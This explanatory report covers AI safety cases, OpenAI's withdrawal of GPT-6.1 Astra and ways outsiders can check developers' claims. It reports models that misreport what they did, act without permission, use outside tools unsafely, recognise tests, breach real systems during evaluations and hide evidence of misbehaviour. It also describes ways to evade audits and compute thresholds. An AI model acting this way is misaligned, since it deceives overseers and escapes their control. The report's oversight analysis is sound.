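Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument for a system's safety is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw alone then contributes a risk of 1 in 10,000, however small the risk calculated in the argument. A developer could lower this figure by adding a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions. That is hard when a model that can tell when it is being tested could undermine several kinds of evidence at once.

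Experts consulted for *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* thought that developers would be able to write some convincing safety cases before AI could cause a catastrophe, but that comprehensive ones were unlikely for at least four years. They said the main obstacles included disagreement about methods and gaps in basic science.

### OpenAI's proposal and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

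OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) that structured safety documentation "should be required" before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star." The company acknowledged that it would be difficult to make such cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behavior appears at each level of capability.

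The guidelines apply much of the evidence described above. Developers would track how often models recognize tests and set a level at which the run may not go ahead. They would keep unalterable records of agents' activity and look for gaps in the containment by having saved versions of the models in training attack it. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover training but not deployment.

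In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi welcomed the list but doubted that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried that it relies on enumerating risks, which leaves out any that nobody has listed. He also wanted attempted misbehavior to count as an incident even when a safeguard stopped it. Counting attempts would make it easier to estimate how often a disaster might occur, since attempts are more common than disasters and so provide more data.

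The proposal followed a summer in which developers had failed to keep agents within the scope of their tasks. Free Press Journal reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models, and wrote that during research it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". By then it had made safety cases part of its own process.

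Internal tests changed one release decision. On September 28 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it sometimes continued a task without asking permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. But it had improved at persisting with difficult work. Persistence may conflict with staying within limits, since an agent that keeps trying after an obstacle may also keep trying after a prohibition.

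The decision is good evidence that tests can catch a bad disposition before release, but much weaker evidence about models that pass, because the result depends on the test. OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting safety limits, but Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations. Both findings can be true if Astra behaves well in most situations and badly in the few that a risk limit is mainly meant to cover.

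Researchers have also made progress in repairing known failures. Anthropic's August 2026 study examined how automated researchers, AI systems that do research, could repair alignment failures. If such repairs prove reliable, developers could fix known problems much faster. They would still need a way to tell whether a repair had changed the model's disposition or only its behavior when tested.

### Ruling out a capability and ruling out a disposition

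The requirement to rule out a dangerous capability is *met* for models that fall far short of it, provided that testers train the model to do its best, give it good tools and leave a wide margin. The requirement is *testable but not met* for the most capable models. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and later concluded that it had. As models approach a threshold, the margin disappears and the result depends on how well the testers drew out the model's abilities.

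Whether a model lacks a dangerous disposition is *not yet testable* with the confidence that a limit on extinction risk would require. Researchers can show that a model has a bad disposition by observing the bad behavior, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But a model that behaves well in every test may be safe, may have recognized the tests, or may never have met the situation in which it would do harm. Written reasoning and probes can help distinguish these cases, but written reasoning is becoming less informative, and nobody has checked probes against real cases of hidden intent. For now, a developer that wants to use such a model has to argue that its safeguards would work even if the model had a bad disposition.

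## Letting outsiders check developers' claims

Governance demands come mostly from people outside the company, such as job applicants and voters. Even accurate test results from a developer cannot settle those demands, because outsiders cannot tell an honest report from a selective one. This problem affects all three demands. Employers in New York decide for themselves whether the city's hiring law covers them, AI companies grade their own chatbots for political bias, and a laboratory judges whether its model has crossed a danger threshold it wrote itself.

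As an invented example, suppose half of all models are safe. Developers of safe models publish a favorable report 95% of the time, and developers of unsafe ones do so 60% of the time, perhaps through wishful thinking. A reader who sees a favorable report should raise the probability that the model is safe from 50% to only 61%. If an outside auditor passes 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones, a pass alone raises the probability from 50% to 90%.

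OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) makes a similar case, arguing that outside assessments help validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. Critch's scheme also depends on such assessments, because a company that shows it can meet a demand will change lawmakers' expectations only if they have reason to believe the company.

### A catalogue of missing tools

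Reuel and colleagues published their catalogue of open problems in 2024 and revised it in 2025. It sorts the problems by capacity, meaning something that people need to be able to do in order to govern AI, and by target, the part of AI they need to do it to. There are six capacities:

- **Assessment:** evaluating systems and their effects
- **Access:** examining systems and obtaining data about them
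- **Verification:** confirming developers' claims
- **Security:** protecting systems from theft and tampering
- **Operationalization:** turning legal and ethical aims into technical requirements
- **Ecosystem monitoring:** following how AI develops across the world

The four targets are data, computing power (usually called compute), models and deployment. Outside checks depend mainly on access and verification, which raise different problems for each target:

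| Target | Access | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Letting outsiders study a dataset without exposing private records | Confirming which data a developer trained on |
| Compute | Giving outside researchers enough computing power | Confirming where chips are and what they are running |
| Models | Letting outsiders examine a model | Confirming a model's properties and training history |
| Deployment | Giving outsiders user logs | Confirming audit results and the origin of content |

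Reuel and colleagues take no position on whether governments should use these tools, and they call many of them speculative. Some of the aims also conflict. For example, giving many people access to a model makes it harder to secure.

### What each level of access can reveal

At the lowest level of access, an auditor can only send a model questions and read the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025, when each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. Researchers also needed only queries to catch chatbots giving voters wrong deadlines. Queries can prove that a bad behavior exists but not that it is absent, and querying public models reveals nothing about models that a company uses only internally. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is very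 hard to learn much from such tests beyond the settings tested.

Usage logs would help most with civic integrity, because they show how many people a mistake reached. Suppose 500,000 people ask a chatbot for a registration deadline, and an auditor checks a random 1,000 of the answers and finds 20 wrong. The error rate is probably between 1.3% and 3.1%, so roughly 6,500 to 15,000 people got a wrong date. The auditor could also see whether the errors were concentrated in one state. But people tell chatbots about their health and politics, so companies have good reason to protect these records. Even the evaluators with the widest access at Anthropic cannot see customer data.

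With access to training data, auditors can explain a gap between groups that they found by querying a model. If a hiring tool selects too few women, an auditor with the data can check whether managers had rated women below men with the same sales figures. If they had, that would suggest correcting the ratings instead of adjusting the tool's cut-off. Reuel and colleagues note that a dataset can be biased because of its overall mix even if no single record is objectionable, and that nobody has settled which measures of the mix matter.

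The records behind a hiring tool may fit on a laptop, but FineWeb, a public collection of text for training language models, takes up 45 terabytes. The ROOTS search tool lets researchers examine a 1.6-terabyte collection, but it doesn't support other large datasets. An auditor without access to the training data can look for traces of it in the model's behavior, such as unusual confidence about a particular passage, but these methods are not yet robust.

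An auditor with access to a model's internals can check the methods that depend on them, such as Karvonen and Marks' edit to hiring models, probes for deception, and further training to recover hidden abilities.

The highest level adds documents and conversations with staff. These matter most for catastrophic risk, where much of the case for safety rests on a company's own judgment. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private evidence METR received, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For a 2025 review, METR also interviewed key employees.

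METR judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey on how people used the model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. METR could not have found these flaws by querying the model, because they were in Anthropic's reasoning.

Access is of limited use if outsiders have too little time to use it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. The records may also become less reliable. In October METR warned that AI systems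 were starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior, and urged developers to protect the tools that record what agents do.

### Whether the audited model is the one in use

An audit is of little use to the public if the company then serves a different model. The simplest safeguard is a hash of the audited model's file, as in provenance records. Anyone who later receives the model's file can use the hash to check that it is the one the auditor examined. Hashing takes very little computation, but it doesn't prove that the company's servers are running that file.

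An auditor can test the servers by comparing their answers with answers from the audited model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) did this for 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave detectably different answers from the versions Meta had published. The method is cheap to run, but it can miss rare differences. If a substitute model behaves differently on one question in 100,000, an auditor who chooses questions at random needs to ask about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding a difference.

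Secure hardware offers more direct evidence. Some processors can sign a statement of which program they have loaded, a feature called remote attestation. Nvidia sells AI chips that support it, and a 2024 benchmark by Zhu and colleagues found that running such a chip in its secure mode slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%. But the owner of the machine may be the one trying to cheat. In October 2025 researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract signing keys from supposedly secure server processors. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a company has if it runs its own servers.

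A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer without relying on the hardware or exposing the model. The 2024 paper *zkLLM* reports that one proof took up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the most capable models are probably much larger. Proving every answer would be far too expensive, so an auditor would have to rely on spot checks. If a company uses an unaudited model for a share q of its answers, and must keep a tamper-proof log from which the auditor picks n answers at random, the chance of catching it is

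1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With 100 checks, the auditor would have a 99.4% chance of catching a company that substituted 5% of its answers, but only about a 10% chance if it substituted 0.1%. At 15 minutes each, the 100 proofs would take 25 hours. An auditor who held a copy of the model could rerun the sampled questions instead, so these proofs are mainly useful when a company won't let anyone else hold a copy.

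None of these methods shows that the model is safe. They also have to cover the instructions and filters around the model, because changing either can change what users see.

### Checking a promise to slow down

Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic could probably confirm the training delay the company promised in November. An agreement between rival companies or countries would need checks that don't depend on the developer's goodwill. Most proposals focus on chips. Barnett and Scher point out that training the most capable models takes many thousands of advanced chips, so it is relatively visible, although this could change.

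One check estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to answer a signal:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server's query over fiber in 10 milliseconds, round trip, must be within 1,000 km of the server. Someone hiding a chip's location can delay the answer but can't speed it up, so a distant chip can't pass for a nearby one unless someone extracts its secret key and puts it in a closer machine. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that customers could install to locate its chips. Chips without the software would not be located, and a chip's location does not show what it is being used for.

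Cloud companies already collect general data about how customers use their machines. Reuel and colleagues ask whether those data could be used to classify workloads as training a model, everyday use of a model, or work unrelated to AI, without invading customers' privacy. They treat this as an unsolved research problem. A customer could disguise training by adding misleading activity or by dividing the work among several accounts and providers.

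The California and New York laws begin to apply at training runs of 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a run of that size would take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. If the developer divided the work equally among 20 accounts, each would use about 1,450 chips and perform 5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Splitting the work across distant sites would slow the training, but how much is another of the catalogue's open questions.

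Technical definitions can also leave loopholes. Reuel and colleagues cite Nvidia's A800 chip, which complied with the US export controls of October 2022 but could still perform complex AI tasks. It sold well in China until the United States updated the rules a year later.

Inspectors could visit a data center, count the chips and compare its electricity use with what the owner declared. If each of the 29,000 chips needed 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the site would draw about 40 megawatts, which would be hard to hide from the power company. But electricity use alone doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. Small sites are also easier to conceal.

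International inspections remain a proposal. Barnett and Scher say it is still an open question how governments could make sure that even the chips they know about are not being used to break a halt.

Any system that can detect a forbidden training run can also be used to watch legitimate users. Reuel and colleagues warn that hardware monitoring of the largest projects could become unreasonable surveillance of individuals who use the same chips. Designers can reduce this danger by building the system to report only whether a run exceeds the limit, though people would still have to trust whoever controls the software.

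### Audit duties and pledges in 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers in force to check developers' claims. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself or through independent experts. It can require access to a model through an API or to its source code. In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028.

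The White House accord of September 2026 adds only a voluntary pledge to use outside auditors. Earlier that month, Anthropic had promised to embed outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to do the same. By mid-November the two companies had announced seven arrangements, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe:

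| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with employee-like access; Anthropic cannot veto findings |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Narrow access; needs approval to publish |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Models' abilities and behavior | Early stage |
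| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six staff for four months |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Model internals during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of the company's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |

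OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Zvi's most serious criticism is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which matters because companies set most of the limits on catastrophic risk themselves.

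The completed work is narrower than the pledges but useful. Before the autumn announcements, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* had described the group's early tests of companies' models as informal pilots, without commitments about access. In 2026 METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before their release. Its staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents, and later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's with a researcher from Redwood. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI will run into January, so its findings are not yet available.

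### Secrets, redactions and interviews

Companies worry that evaluators will leak trade secrets. METR's team at Anthropic cannot routinely see the architecture of the company's models, because evaluators may also work for Anthropic's competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. The concern is reasonable, since an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems, but it believed they had not reached sensitive information.

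The information a company wants to hide may be the evidence outsiders need. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Under the terms that followed, Anthropic can require METR to remove certain narrow kinds of information, and METR can publicly object without revealing what it removed. OpenAI can request redactions from Transluce and has barred it from publishing results about models used only inside the company. That ban leaves a serious gap, because the models in the Hugging Face break-in included an unreleased one. Transluce will at least give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

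An evaluator who has read the full text can also tell the public whether the redacted parts matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that, except where noted, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR on this, but they don't have to rely on the companies' own assurances.

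Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview freely. In October the company dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, employees who fear dismissal will be less likely to tell evaluators where to look.

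### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the sensible standard that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's evaluation work for Anthropic is hard to reconcile with that standard. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

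Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so a nonprofit can pay for this kind of work at a few companies. But donations may not cover annual audits of a whole industry, and they leave the evaluators dependent on their donors. A regulator could instead charge every developer a fee and assign the auditors itself, so that developers would still pay but could not hire a more lenient firm.

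Who chooses an auditor may matter as much as who pays it. OpenAI and Anthropic each decide which organizations to invite, and OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who work on its premises. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

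Two California bills introduced in 2025 proposed ways to set up an AI auditing profession. SB 813 would have let the state designate private organizations to certify AI systems, and certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection would give developers a reason to seek certification, but certifiers could end up competing for their business by being lenient. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and let the public report auditors' misconduct. Enrollment would make bad auditors easier to identify, but it would not by itself fund competent auditing.

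### What follows a failed audit

After METR found that Anthropic's report did not support its conclusion, it could publish that judgment but could not make Anthropic act on it. By contrast, the European Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and can impose fines as large as those for breaking the EU's marking rules.

Outside findings can also reach the courts. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The court will have to judge that claim and may be able to compel documents that a voluntary evaluator could only request.

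Penalties must be large enough to make companies fix problems, but severe ones also give companies a reason to hide those problems from auditors. American aviation regulators address a similar difficulty by waiving some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. An AI regulator could likewise give developers time to repair faults they disclose, but heavily punish those that substitute a different model or withhold records. If a fault could cause a catastrophe, the regulator would also need the power to halt use of the model during the repair.
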